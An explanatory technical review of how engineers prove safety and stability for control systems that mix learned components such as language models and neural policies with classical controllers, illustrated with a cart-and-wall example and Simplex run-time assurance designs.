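# Verification and stability of control systems that combine learned agents with classical controllers

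## How a layered control system works, and what safety and stability mean

A control system makes a machine or process behave as its designers intend by measuring what it does and adjusting its inputs. Examples include cruise control in cars and the systems that hold an aircraft level, keep a chemical reactor at temperature or balance supply and demand on a power grid. For most of the field's history, engineers used equations to derive, by hand, the rules that turn measurements into inputs, and they could often prove that the resulting system would behave as intended. Many newer machines combine such rules with components that learned their behaviour from data, such as neural networks that steer, language models that pick goals and robot models that turn camera images into movement. The question is what engineers can still prove about the combined system.

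Control engineers call the machine or process the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, is enough to predict what the plant will do next; for a car on a straight road, position and speed are usually enough. A command is an input that the controller sets, such as an acceleration. Feedback means computing the command from the measured state instead of following a fixed schedule. It matters because a machine that follows a fixed schedule can drift away from its plan. Csomay-Shanklin (2025), in *Layered Control Architectures*, bounds the error of a robot that replays a precomputed plan, and the bound grows exponentially with time. A small mismatch between the model and the machine pushes the robot off the plan. The planned command is then slightly wrong for the robot's actual state, which pushes the robot further off.

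### Three layers, and how Apollo used them

Complex machines rarely have a single controller. *Toward a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes three layers that recur across very different systems. At the top, a decision-making layer sets the machine's goals, such as which places to visit and in what order. It works slowly and uses logic more than calculus. Below it, a trajectory-planning layer turns each goal into a path through space and time. At the bottom, a feedback-control layer, which has to be simple so that it can run fast, keeps the machine on that path despite gusts, bumps and errors in the model.

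Their opening example is guidance, navigation and control, the scheme that took Apollo to the Moon. *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (Klumpp, 1971) describes how it worked during the landing. People made the top-level decisions. Engineers on the ground computed target positions and velocities and loaded them shortly before launch, and during the approach the commander could pick a different landing site by eye. Guidance, the planning layer, recalculated the size and direction of the engine's thrust every two seconds, or every second for vertical speed in the final descent, from about 30 m up. It passed the direction to a routine that turned the spacecraft and the size to a routine that set the throttle. Below these, a digital autopilot ran ten times a second to hold the spacecraft's attitude. Navigation estimated position and velocity from inertial sensors and a landing radar.

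The lower layers did not always carry out what guidance commanded. The descent engine could run at full throttle or at 11 to 65 per cent of its rated thrust. Between 65 per cent and full throttle, the fuel and oxidiser flowed in the wrong proportions and eroded the nozzle, so the throttle routine gave full throttle when guidance commanded a thrust in that range. Mismatches like this cause much of the difficulty in proving anything about a stack. The usual remedy is for the planner to send a reference trajectory down to the feedback layer, and for the feedback layer to send its tracking error back up. In an example from Matni and colleagues, a wheeled robot must stay within one unit of the centre of a square along each axis. The feedback layer is guaranteed to keep the robot within 0.05 units of its planned path, so the planner keeps the path within 0.95 units of the centre.

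Present-day robots run the same scheme faster. Their motor controllers often run above 1,000 cycles a second. Researchers had ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walk across stepping stones using a planner that ran at about 30 cycles a second above a whole-body controller that ran at 400. When both layers enforced the constraint on where the feet could land, the robot missed no stone in 140 steps. It had five failures when only the whole-body controller enforced the constraint and six when only the planner did.

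The standard tool of the bottom layer is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the command as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Matni and colleagues stress that this works even on robots with highly nonlinear dynamics, because the loop is fast and acts only on the error. For planning, a common choice is model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, an MPC controller uses a model to optimise the plant's path over a short horizon, subject to constraints such as obstacles, and applies only the first step of the resulting plan. It then measures the state again and repeats the optimisation.

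### A cart, a wall and safety

Consider a cart rolling towards a wall. Its state is two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The command u is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, and the motor and brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s² either way. Writing a prime for a rate of change:

d′ = −v,  v′ = u,  −5 ≤ u ≤ 5

Under full braking the cart loses 5 m/s every second, so from speed v it stops after v/5 seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so its stopping distance is (v/2) × (v/5) = v²/10. That is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. The system needs a fast layer because, at 10 m/s, a controller that updates every two seconds lets the cart roll 20 m between updates, twice its stopping distance.

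The specification says that the cart must not crash, so the safe set is d ≥ 0 (coming to rest against the wall is allowed). Some states in that set are already lost. A cart 8 m away at 10 m/s has hit nothing yet, but even with full braking it reaches the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The states from which a collision can still be avoided are those with

d ≥ v²/10 when the cart is approaching, and any d ≥ 0 when it is standing still or moving away.

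This is the recoverable set for the simplest backup controller, a trusted fallback that brakes fully until the cart stops and then holds it there. No other controller could recover from more states, because none can slow the cart faster.

Csomay-Shanklin calls a system safe on a set if the set is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside never leaves. To prove safety, one therefore looks for an invariant set that lies within the safe set and contains the starting state. A result of Nagumo's from the 1940s makes it possible to prove invariance by checking only the boundary, without knowing every future trajectory. If the set consists of the states where some smooth function h is at least zero, it is invariant exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

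For the approaching cart, take h = d − v²/10. Then h′ = −v − (v/5)u, which is zero under full braking (u = −5) and negative under any gentler braking. If the cart is on the boundary, where h = 0, full braking keeps it there until it stops at the wall, and no other command keeps it recoverable. A safety filter, a module that corrects commands just before they reach the plant, therefore has to enforce an inequality of this kind, which here is h′ ≥ 0 when h = 0.

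### Stability

Stability concerns whether the plant settles where it should. A target state is stable if, for any tolerance one names, the plant stays within that tolerance for ever provided that it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the plant also converges to it. Lyapunov showed in 1892 how to establish this without solving for a single trajectory. Let x′ = f(x) be the law of motion of the plant and its controller together, with target x\*, and find an energy-like function V with

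V(x\*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 elsewhere,  V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0

If such a function exists, the target is stable. If V′ is strictly negative everywhere except at the target, the target is asymptotically stable. Like Nagumo's condition, this one is checked point by point. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, groups functions like V and h as control certificates.

Suppose the cart should park 1 m from the wall, and let e = d − 1 be its distance from the parking spot. A PID rule without the integral term is u = e − cv, where c is a damping weight that the engineer picks. The e term pulls the cart towards the spot, and the −cv term slows it down. Take V = ½v² + ½e². Then V′ = v(e − cv) − ev = −cv², which is never positive, so the parking spot is stable. V′ is also zero if the cart stops away from the spot, but the command there is not zero, so the cart starts moving again and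 eventually converges to the spot. Matni and colleagues give essentially this argument for robots with a motor for every degree of freedom.

Suppose the cart starts from rest, 5 m from the wall. With c = 2, it glides to the 1 m mark and stops. With c = 0.2, it would swing about 2.9 m past the mark before turning back, but the wall is only 1 m past the mark, so the cart crashes. The command stays within its limits in both cases, and the same proof of stability applies to both, since V contains no term for the wall.

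The converse failure, a system that is safe but not stable in any sense, is easier to produce. If a cart in the recoverable set applies u = −5 forever, it will never hit the wall, but it will back away from it faster and faster without settling anywhere.

Real plants also get pushed about, by wind, by measurement errors, or by an upper layer that keeps moving the target. The property that covers this is input-to-state stability, which Sontag introduced in 1989. As defined by Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, it requires a bound of the form

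|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖w‖)

Here x is the deviation from the target and ‖w‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. The term β fades to zero with time, so eventually the bound depends only on γ, which is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. For the cart with c = 2, a steady push of w m/s² towards the wall moves the resting place w metres closer to it. A push of 0.5 m/s² leaves the cart half a metre from the target, and a push of more than 1 m/s² drives it into the wall. The deviation is bounded in each case, but the cart is safe only if the bound is smaller than the margin.

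A system can be stable without being input-to-state stable. Sontag gives the example x′ = −arctan x + w, which settles to zero when the disturbance w is zero. Since the arctangent never exceeds about 1.57, a constant disturbance of w = 2 makes x grow without limit. Input-to-state stable systems keep the property when connected in series, which makes it useful for layered controllers. However, *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) applies the ordinary definition only where the disturbance distribution is bounded, and Gaussian noise, the usual textbook model of sensor error, is unbounded.

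### What learned components add, and why the proofs stop short

In the cart example, the state, the goal, the constraint and the law of motion were all known in advance. Nobody can write down the equivalents for "tidy the kitchen", which is the main reason for putting learned components into the stack.

A reinforcement-learning policy is a controller, usually a neural network, trained by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to increase a numerical reward. It can handle dynamics that are too complicated to optimise while the system runs. But according to Csomay-Shanklin, training often takes millions of simulated samples, the policies often generalise poorly beyond their training conditions, and the method does not guarantee that constraints hold.

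A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools or controllers, so that the text it produces triggers actions. In Csomay-Shanklin's scheme, the language model translates a request such as "get me an apple" into a goal state and a set of constraints, and the layers below compute how to reach that state.

A vision-language-action model outputs robot motion from camera images and an instruction. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one that controls a humanoid robot. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a second network sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third issues actuator commands 1,000 times a second. The layers are arranged much as in the classical stack, but all three are learned. The bottom layer, a network with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

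Checking Lyapunov's or Nagumo's condition requires the law of motion of the plant and controller together, and a proof that an inequality holds at every relevant state. The parking rule had one free number. A network with ten million is still a formula, but it is too large for anyone to do the algebra by hand. If the network reads camera images, the proof also needs an equation that gives the pixels for every state of the world, which nobody has. A language model is also sensitive to wording and often somewhat random. Even without the randomness, it could make the same mistake every time, and *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a design for factories, points out that deterministic output does not by itself guarantee safety.

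The source of the training data also matters, because a learned policy's actions may take the plant into states that are rare in that data. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this distribution shift separately from the one caused by an inaccurate model of the plant, and uses a different layer to handle each. Matni and colleagues exclude learning from their theory.

### Proof, statistics and testing

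A proof covers every state and disturbance that its assumptions allow, including those no one thought to test, but its guarantee may not hold if an assumption is false. For example, if a wet floor cuts the cart's braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s becomes 12.5 m, and the recoverable set derived above includes states from which the cart will crash.

A statistical guarantee uses a sample of runs to bound the probability of failure at a stated confidence. After n independent runs without a failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. ANYmal's 140 steps without a failure would put the rate below about 2 per cent per step if successive steps of one robot counted as independent trials, which they probably don't. A rate of 2 per cent would still mean many falls for a robot that takes thousands of steps a day. Showing that the rate is below one in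 a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and the result holds only for conditions like the ones sampled.

Testing in the everyday sense means running the system and watching it. This finds faults, but reveals very little about how often they occur unless the attempts are recorded. In Figure's four-minute demonstration, its robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in the right order. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that there were no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took. At the same 95 per cent confidence, a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

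Different layers of the same control system can have different kinds of evidence behind them. In the systems that *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys, the formal guarantees apply to the control layer, while the language model acts as a slow supervisor. RT-2, a model that outputs robot actions directly, has essentially no formal guarantees.

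## Which decisions the learned component is allowed to make

What engineers can prove about a stack depends on which signals the learned component can change. If a language model writes a controller's code before the plant starts, engineers can check that code as if a person had written it. If the model drives the motors, there may be nothing to check except the model. Most systems fall between these two cases, and the cart can illustrate the options. It parks 1 m from the wall using the rule u = e − cv, where e is the distance to the parking spot, v is the speed and c is the damping weight.

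### From writing the code to driving the motors

A learned component that works offline has the least influence on the running plant:

specification → language model → controller code → verification → plant

LLM4PLC, one of the systems in the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, uses a language model to write programs for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory equipment. The model can be slow and its answers can vary, because only verified code runs on the controller. The specification is the weak point, because verification can't catch violations of a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as avoiding a wall.

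A model can also stay connected and supply references, meaning targets for a classical controller to track:

instruction → language model → target → classical controller → plant

The classical controller still reads the sensors and computes every command, but it tracks a bad target as accurately as a good one. If the model put the parking spot half a metre behind the wall, the stable parking rule would drive the cart into it. SwarmGPT, a system for choreographing drones, uses a language model to generate waypoints and an optimisation step to correct them before the drones fly.

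Instead of a target, the model may set the controller's gains or constraints:

situation → language model → gains or constraints → classical controller → plant

LanguageMPC turns a language model's high-level driving decisions into parameters for an MPC controller. A controller of this kind keeps its last parameters between calls to the model, so if a call times out, the plant keeps running on old settings. An agent that can change the constraints could also relax the one that keeps the plant safe.

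An agent may choose between finished controllers:

state and task → agent → choice of controller → plant

In SayCan, a robot system, a language model proposes skills from a fixed set, and a learned value function rules out those that the robot can't carry out from its current state. Each skill's controller may come with its own proof, but those proofs don't cover switching between controllers. A fixed set of skills also limits what the robot can do. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model chose predefined motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at the easier of two tests. When it controlled the robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at the harder test, compared with 30 per cent for a classical control stack. Some of the difference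 between the model's two results may come from the images, since it worked from text when choosing predefined motions.

The learned component may instead add a bounded correction to a classical command. For the cart, this could be

u = e − 2v + Δ,  −0.5 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.5

where a network chooses Δ. As long as the total command stays within the cart's limits, the network can never push the cart more than half a metre from the path it would have taken anyway, however fast Δ changes. The proof needs the bound on Δ and nothing else about the network. It does depend on the damping. With c = 0.2, a network that pushed in time with the cart's swings could build up a deviation of about 3.2 m. The closest example in the survey is an MPC controller for ships, in which a language model estimates the dynamics that the ship's model leaves out. The estimate changes the controller's predictions, so limiting it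 doesn't limit the command in such a simple way.

The learned component has the most authority when it commands the actuators:

sensor readings and instruction → network → actuators

The bottom network of the Helix 02 humanoid is a clear case of direct control, though people often use the term more loosely. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra selects a robot's motion targets with no pretrained motor policy between it and the robot, but something still has to turn each target into motor torques. This is closer to supplying references than to direct control.

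### When the learned part is at the bottom

Many legged robots reverse the usual order:

map → classical planner → velocity or footholds → learned tracking policy → joints

Using a learned controller for walking makes sense because a foot's contact with the ground is hard to model, whereas obstacles on a map are comparatively easy. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking controller that the company trained entirely in simulation. Thousands of virtual humanoids with different physical parameters trained on varied terrain and coped with trips and shoves. The resulting network ran on the real robot without further tuning.

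The wheeled robot's planner could rely on a guaranteed limit on tracking error. If the feedback layer is a neural network, engineers can often only measure that error, and the measurement may not hold on a more slippery floor. In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Naibei and colleagues (2026) propose using classical methods in both layers of a care robot. A classical planner would choose tasks that a person can read and understand, an MPC controller would move the robot, and learning would adjust parts of both. They argue that probabilistic learning can make harm much rarer but can't supply a comprehensive guarantee.

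Which decisions to give a learned component also depends on what it's good at. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave the same language models several kinds of authority over simulated robots. No model could get a humanoid up from the floor, whether by commanding its joints or by writing a controller. Several could write a Python program that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. They could also complete some navigation tasks by sending forward, sideways and turning speeds to a pretrained walking policy. But when a language model supervised a vision-language-action model that moved a robot arm, the pair did worse overall than that model alone. The strongest supervisors helped only on tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do by itself.

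### Three classifications

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the ability to generate commands without outside intervention, given a fixed control architecture. Agency is the authority to change that architecture while the system runs. A thermostat has autonomy but no agency. The same goes for a walking network whose weights stay fixed after training, however complicated its behaviour. Their five levels of agency depend on what the agent can change:

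1. It changes nothing. Any switching follows a rule that the designers fixed in advance.
2. It accumulates memory and adjusts the controller's parameters.
3. It selects among predefined tools or controllers.
4. It rearranges the components, for example by inserting a state estimator and a planner between the sensors and the controller.
5. It revises the goals and the design, within limits that the designers set.

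Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. Choices made before deployment don't count toward an agent's level. Eslami and Yu use the hierarchy to derive stability conditions, which become stricter as the agent gains powers.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* sorts systems by which guarantees still hold. In its design-time category, engineers verify the language model's output before using it, so classical guarantees apply in full. In the supervisory category, the model sets parameters while the plant runs, and a certified inner loop remains stable. In the LLM-dominant category, the model plans or acts in the loop, and the evidence is weak or purely empirical.

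The third scheme comes from power grids. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, classify an agent by where its output takes effect without a human in between, which they call its closing position:

- M-I: nowhere, because the agent only observes.
- M-II: on the operators' desks, as advice such as a day-ahead plan.
- M-III: in the optimisation models that schedule the grid, with human approval at checkpoints.
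- M-IV: on physical equipment, within an envelope that a human sets.
- M-V: in commitments to other parties, which people can only audit afterwards.

A separate scale, from A0 (no agent) to A5, describes how much the agent may do. At A2 it advises, at A3 it may set up optimisation problems but not carry out the solutions, and at A4 it may act within an approved envelope. Operators should promote an agent based on evidence from rare conditions, not on its number of uneventful hours. At A4 and A5, they must also regularly run drills that disconnect the agent to test whether staff can take over in time.

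The table classifies three robot and factory systems under each scheme. The placements in the A-CPES column are approximate because that scheme is meant for energy systems.

| System | Eslami and Yu | *Large Language Models in the Loop* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC, writes factory code offline | Level 1 once the code is running | Design-time, strongest guarantee | M-II, A2 |
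| SayCan, chooses a robot's next skill | Level 3 | Supervisory, middle | M-IV, A4 |
| RT-2, outputs robot actions | Level 1 if its weights are fixed | LLM-dominant, weakest guarantee | No level, counts as equipment |

LLM4PLC's code and RT-2 both have the lowest level of agency, because neither changes its own design at run time. LLM4PLC's code nevertheless has the strongest guarantees and RT-2 the weakest, since engineers can verify a short program but not a large network that reads camera images. Low agency is therefore a poor guide to how easy a system is to certify. A-CPES doesn't count RT-2 as an agent. Zhang and colleagues treat a policy with frozen weights as equipment because engineers can test it exhaustively and seal the version. Exhaustive testing seems an optimistic assumption for a network that takes camera images as input.

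The schemes differ in another way on an agent that reschedules power generation during the day. It decides which optimisation problem to solve, including what to do when no solution exists, so it belongs at or near level 5 of agency. In the survey's scheme it's an ordinary supervisor. Zhang and colleagues put it at M-III, where a person approves its work at checkpoints. The levels of agency treat human input as one more signal, so removing the approval step wouldn't change the agent's level, though an operator deciding whether to deploy it would presumably care a great deal about that step.

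Zhang and colleagues also reject handing over authority one piece at a time. They divide a grid agent's work into seven parts, from interpreting goals to remembering past decisions, and argue that each is of little use without the others. For instance, they call an agent that gathers evidence but can't pose problems "an expensive dashboard". They see the choice as where to put the human, since all seven parts run at every closing position. Their argument is about usefulness and isn't supported by an experiment. It may not apply to vehicles and robots, where most of the systems above have only one or two kinds of authority.

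### Does closer coupling weaken the guarantee?

According to *Large Language Models in the Loop*, the closer a language model gets to the fast control loop, the weaker the achievable guarantee. LLM4PLC, SayCan and RT-2 fit this pattern, but the cart is a counterexample.

Suppose a network commands the cart's acceleration directly, subject to a safety filter. The filter passes every command while the distance to the wall is greater than v²/10 and brakes fully once the distance falls to that value. The cart never hits the wall, whatever the network outputs, provided that the cart starts in the recoverable set, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the filter acts without delay.

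Suppose a language model doesn't set the acceleration and only chooses the damping weight c, once a minute. The inner loop is still provably stable for every positive c, including the 0.2 that made the cart hit the wall when it started from rest 5 m away. The safety guarantee is therefore weaker even though the model is more loosely coupled. Engineers could fix this for that starting point by rejecting any c below about 0.81, but then they would be filtering the supervisor's output too.

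The ranking reverses for stability. The filter lets the network move the cart back and forth forever, while the parking rule, on its own, always brings the cart to rest. A design can gain one property while losing the other, which the phrase "the guarantee" obscures.

The survey accepts much of this in discussing future systems. It suggests that a language model could work inside the fast loop if a certified filter ensured stability, and it says that filters provide the only real safety guarantees for swarms coordinated by language models. So the monotonic rule is best read as applying to unfiltered models. It may still describe most present-day robots fairly well, because a filter needs a recoverable set, and that set can be hard to compute. It is a one-line formula for the cart but far harder to compute for a humanoid with 29 joints and changing contacts, and humanoids are among the machines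 for which people most want learned control.

### Are language models too slow for direct control?

The survey gives latency as another reason to keep language models out of the fast loop, and confines them to decisions that take seconds or minutes. The gap was large in July 2026. Berman and colleagues estimated that commanding a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, but their models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models also scored poorly, and slowness can't explain this because the simulator was paused while they worked. In simulated kitchen tasks with a fixed robot arm, where balance doesn't matter, the best model succeeded in only 5.5 per cent of attempts when it controlled the arm directly.

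Results improved quickly after that. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48 per cent success over 42 manipulation tasks, more than 40 publicly available robot policies. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2 per cent on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The robotics company XDOF ran those tests, which included tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index in which general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every architecture designed for robots.

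Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on controlling a simulated 29-joint robot that had to walk, look around and use both hands. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. In 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack. Each model practised a task five times beforehand and kept the notes and code it wrote, so the test mixes direct control with writing programs in advance.

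Language models are now too slow for direct control only when the plant can become unsafe between two decisions. A robot that is losing its balance can't stop and wait for the next decision, as an arm over a table usually can. If a cart is 5 m from the wall and coasts for 2.5 seconds between decisions, its speed limit is about 1.9 m/s. Any faster, and even full braking at the next decision comes too late. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, likewise say that how fast a robot must respond depends on the physical process, and that slow planning can coexist with rapid correction of contacts if their outputs stay consistent.

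*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports unprecedented benchmark scores when the model had many more steps to finish a task, but concludes from trials on eight real robot configurations that physical constraints prevent robots from succeeding just by taking more time. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), direct control used about 23 million tokens per trial, compared with 12 million when a learned policy helped. In the humanoid tests, pretrained whole-body controllers moved the joints.

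These success rates also do not amount to a safety case. Unsafe actions halted the real-robot trials in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. Besides being slow, a language model may be too unpredictable for a fast control loop. Zhang and colleagues keep their agent out of the grid's protection and primary frequency control, which act within milliseconds to seconds, because that equipment must be deterministic enough for engineers to test before installing it. A faster language model would still fail that requirement if its behaviour varied from run to run.

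## Switching from a learned controller to a trusted backup

A plant can be safe under an unpredictable controller as long as a simpler controller can always take over in time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes Simplex, an architecture based on this idea. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, which means monitoring a running system and overriding an untrusted controller before it causes a safety violation. The untrusted controller can also be a person. For example, Auto GCAS takes over an F-16 fighter when the pilot is about to hit the ground.

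### The switching rule and its proof

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The monitor holds a model f of the plant and a description of the recoverable set R. At each check:

1. The monitor reads the state x and the learned controller's command u.
2. It predicts the state at the next check, f(x, u).
3. If f(x, u) is in R, the switch passes u to the plant.
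4. Otherwise, the switch passes the backup's command β(x).

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines R as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and is invariant under the backup controller β, meaning that if x is in R, then so is the next state f(x, β(x)).

Suppose the plant starts in R. If the switch passes u, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked that it will be. If the switch passes the backup's command, the next state is in R by the second property. By induction, the plant is in R at every check, and it is safe at each one because R contains no unsafe state.

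This proof doesn't depend on the learned controller, so the controller can be a network of any size. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that the proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. This makes Simplex attractive for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for machines that contain such models, with Simplex as the run-time layer.

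The proof covers only the moments when the monitor checks. Suppose the cart is 1 mm from the wall, moving towards it at 0.1 m/s, and the network commands gentle braking of 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the cart is again 1 mm from the wall and moving away, which is a recoverable state. In between, it would have gone 1.5 mm into the wall. The monitor therefore has to check the whole motion up to the next check, not only the end point.

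### How early the monitor has to switch

The filter in the previous section acted without delay, but a real monitor runs at intervals, and the cart keeps moving between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s and uses only distance and speed, so it must allow for the worst command, full acceleration towards the wall. At 10 m/s, that command moves the cart 1.025 m before the next check and raises its speed to 10.5 m/s. Stopping then takes 10.5²/10 = 11.025 m. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup whenever the cart is closer than 12.05 m, although the cart could stop in 10 m if it braked at once.

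In general, if T is the time between checks and b is the backup's braking in m/s², the switching distance at speed v is

vT + 2.5T² + (v + 5T)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance that the cart covers before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed. At 10 m/s this gives:

| Time between checks | Backup brakes at 5 m/s² | Backup brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
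| 0.01 s | 10.2 m | 20.3 m |
| 0.1 s | 12.05 m | 23.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 21.25 m | 36.9 m |
| 1 s | 35 m | 57.5 m |

If the check runs every second and the backup brakes half as hard, the backup takes over from the network almost 60 m from the wall. The guarantee still holds, but the learned controller has much less room to be useful.

The monitor can switch later if it uses the network's actual command. If the network commands zero acceleration at 10 m/s, the cart covers 1 m before the next check and then needs 10 m to stop, so the monitor can allow the command at any distance of 11 m or more. Phan and colleagues list this one-step simulation as one of three ways to build the switching rule. Another is the worst-case margin above. The third, for plants with uncertain dynamics, is to compute every state the plant could reach within one step and require all of them to be recoverable.

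### Handing control back

In the original design, the backup kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. That suits a laboratory test but would end most missions early. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, returns control automatically and retrains the network while the backup is active.

The first test used a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. The backup brakes to a stop, turns to a clear heading and drives on until the network can take over. At top speed, the monitor switches to the backup if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle, but it returns control to the network only when the clearance is at least 0.81 m. With a single threshold, the two controllers could swap at every check. A cart approaching a wall, for example, would alternate between full acceleration and full braking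 up to ten times a second, which is safe but hard on the motor and brakes.

While the backup drives, the network keeps computing commands that don't reach the rover. A one-step simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state. In 10,000 runs from random starting positions, the backup took over in 456 and drove for 70,974 steps in total, each of which supplied one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. After the first 20,000 updates, the unrecoverable runs had fallen only to 79, and the number that ran out of time had risen from 35 to 49. The obstacles were in the same places during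 training and testing.

Retraining worked because the network learned from its own unsafe commands. In a separate comparison on a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on the safe commands that had replaced their unsafe ones, and others on the unsafe commands with a penalty attached. The first group output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, while the second group never did.

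The second plant was a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and a network controlled the patient's insulin pump. The backup can't remove insulin from the body, so it can only turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. However, the recoverable set here rules out only low blood sugar. The guarantee doesn't cover high blood sugar because turning off the pump can't lower it.

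### Checking the backup's plan instead of proving the backup

So far, engineers have had to establish in advance what the backup can recover from. If the plant and its constraints are linear, they can compute a backup and a switching rule by a standard method. Nonlinear plants have no such direct method, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021), which presents a design that allows an unverified backup.

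At each check, the backup computes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's command. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the plant stays safe throughout and would stay safe forever if the last command were repeated. The plant then carries out the first command, and the monitor stores the rest. If the monitor rejects a sequence or runs out of time, the plant follows the stored commands from the last accepted sequence.

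For the cart, a sequence could be the network's acceleration for 0.1 s, then full braking to a standstill, then zero acceleration. If the next sequence would make the cart hit the wall, the cart instead brakes as specified in the sequence that the monitor stored one check earlier.

The proof is again by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one. A faulty backup leads to more rejections but not a collision. A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. If the learned controller outputs only recoverable commands, and the backup and monitor never miss a safe sequence when one exists, then the learned controller stays in control throughout.

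Two simulations tested the design. In the first, 12 robots on a circle had to swap sides. Both controllers used model predictive control, with the optimisation cut short to make it unreliable. The monitor rejected ten sequences, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the 1.7 minimum.

In the second, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle, where they would have collided. The backup used neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks were used alone. Black-Box Simplex kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart and a group of fifteen at least 1,500.5 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. It also interfered less where the danger was smaller. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while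 Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, closer to their intended straight lines.

A margin of half a foot was possible only because the simulated aircraft exactly obeyed the monitor's equations. To allow for gusts, the monitor would have to compute every state the aircraft could reach. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven of the simple robots, but Mehmood and colleagues call it intractable for large nonlinear systems. Even simulation may be too slow for big groups. Their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it handled fifteen in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft needed nearly two minutes to cross the circle. When time ran out, the aircraft would follow the stored plan, which was initially to fly in circles.

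### Small recoverable sets and imperfect models

Experiments on delivery robots show how much a cautious backup can cost. The robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used a simple steering rule at 0.5 m/s as the backup and estimated its recoverable set from 1,190,700 simulations. To prevent repeated switching, the backup kept control for at least 12.45 s, the longest recovery in those simulations. (The theory behind such waiting times, known as dwell times, belongs to the stability of switched systems.)

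On a simulated track with sharp turns, a fully trained network averaged 0.73 m/s on its own but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. Under Simplex, it stayed within the limit but averaged only 0.49 m/s, the same as the backup alone, because the recoverable set was small and each intervention was long.

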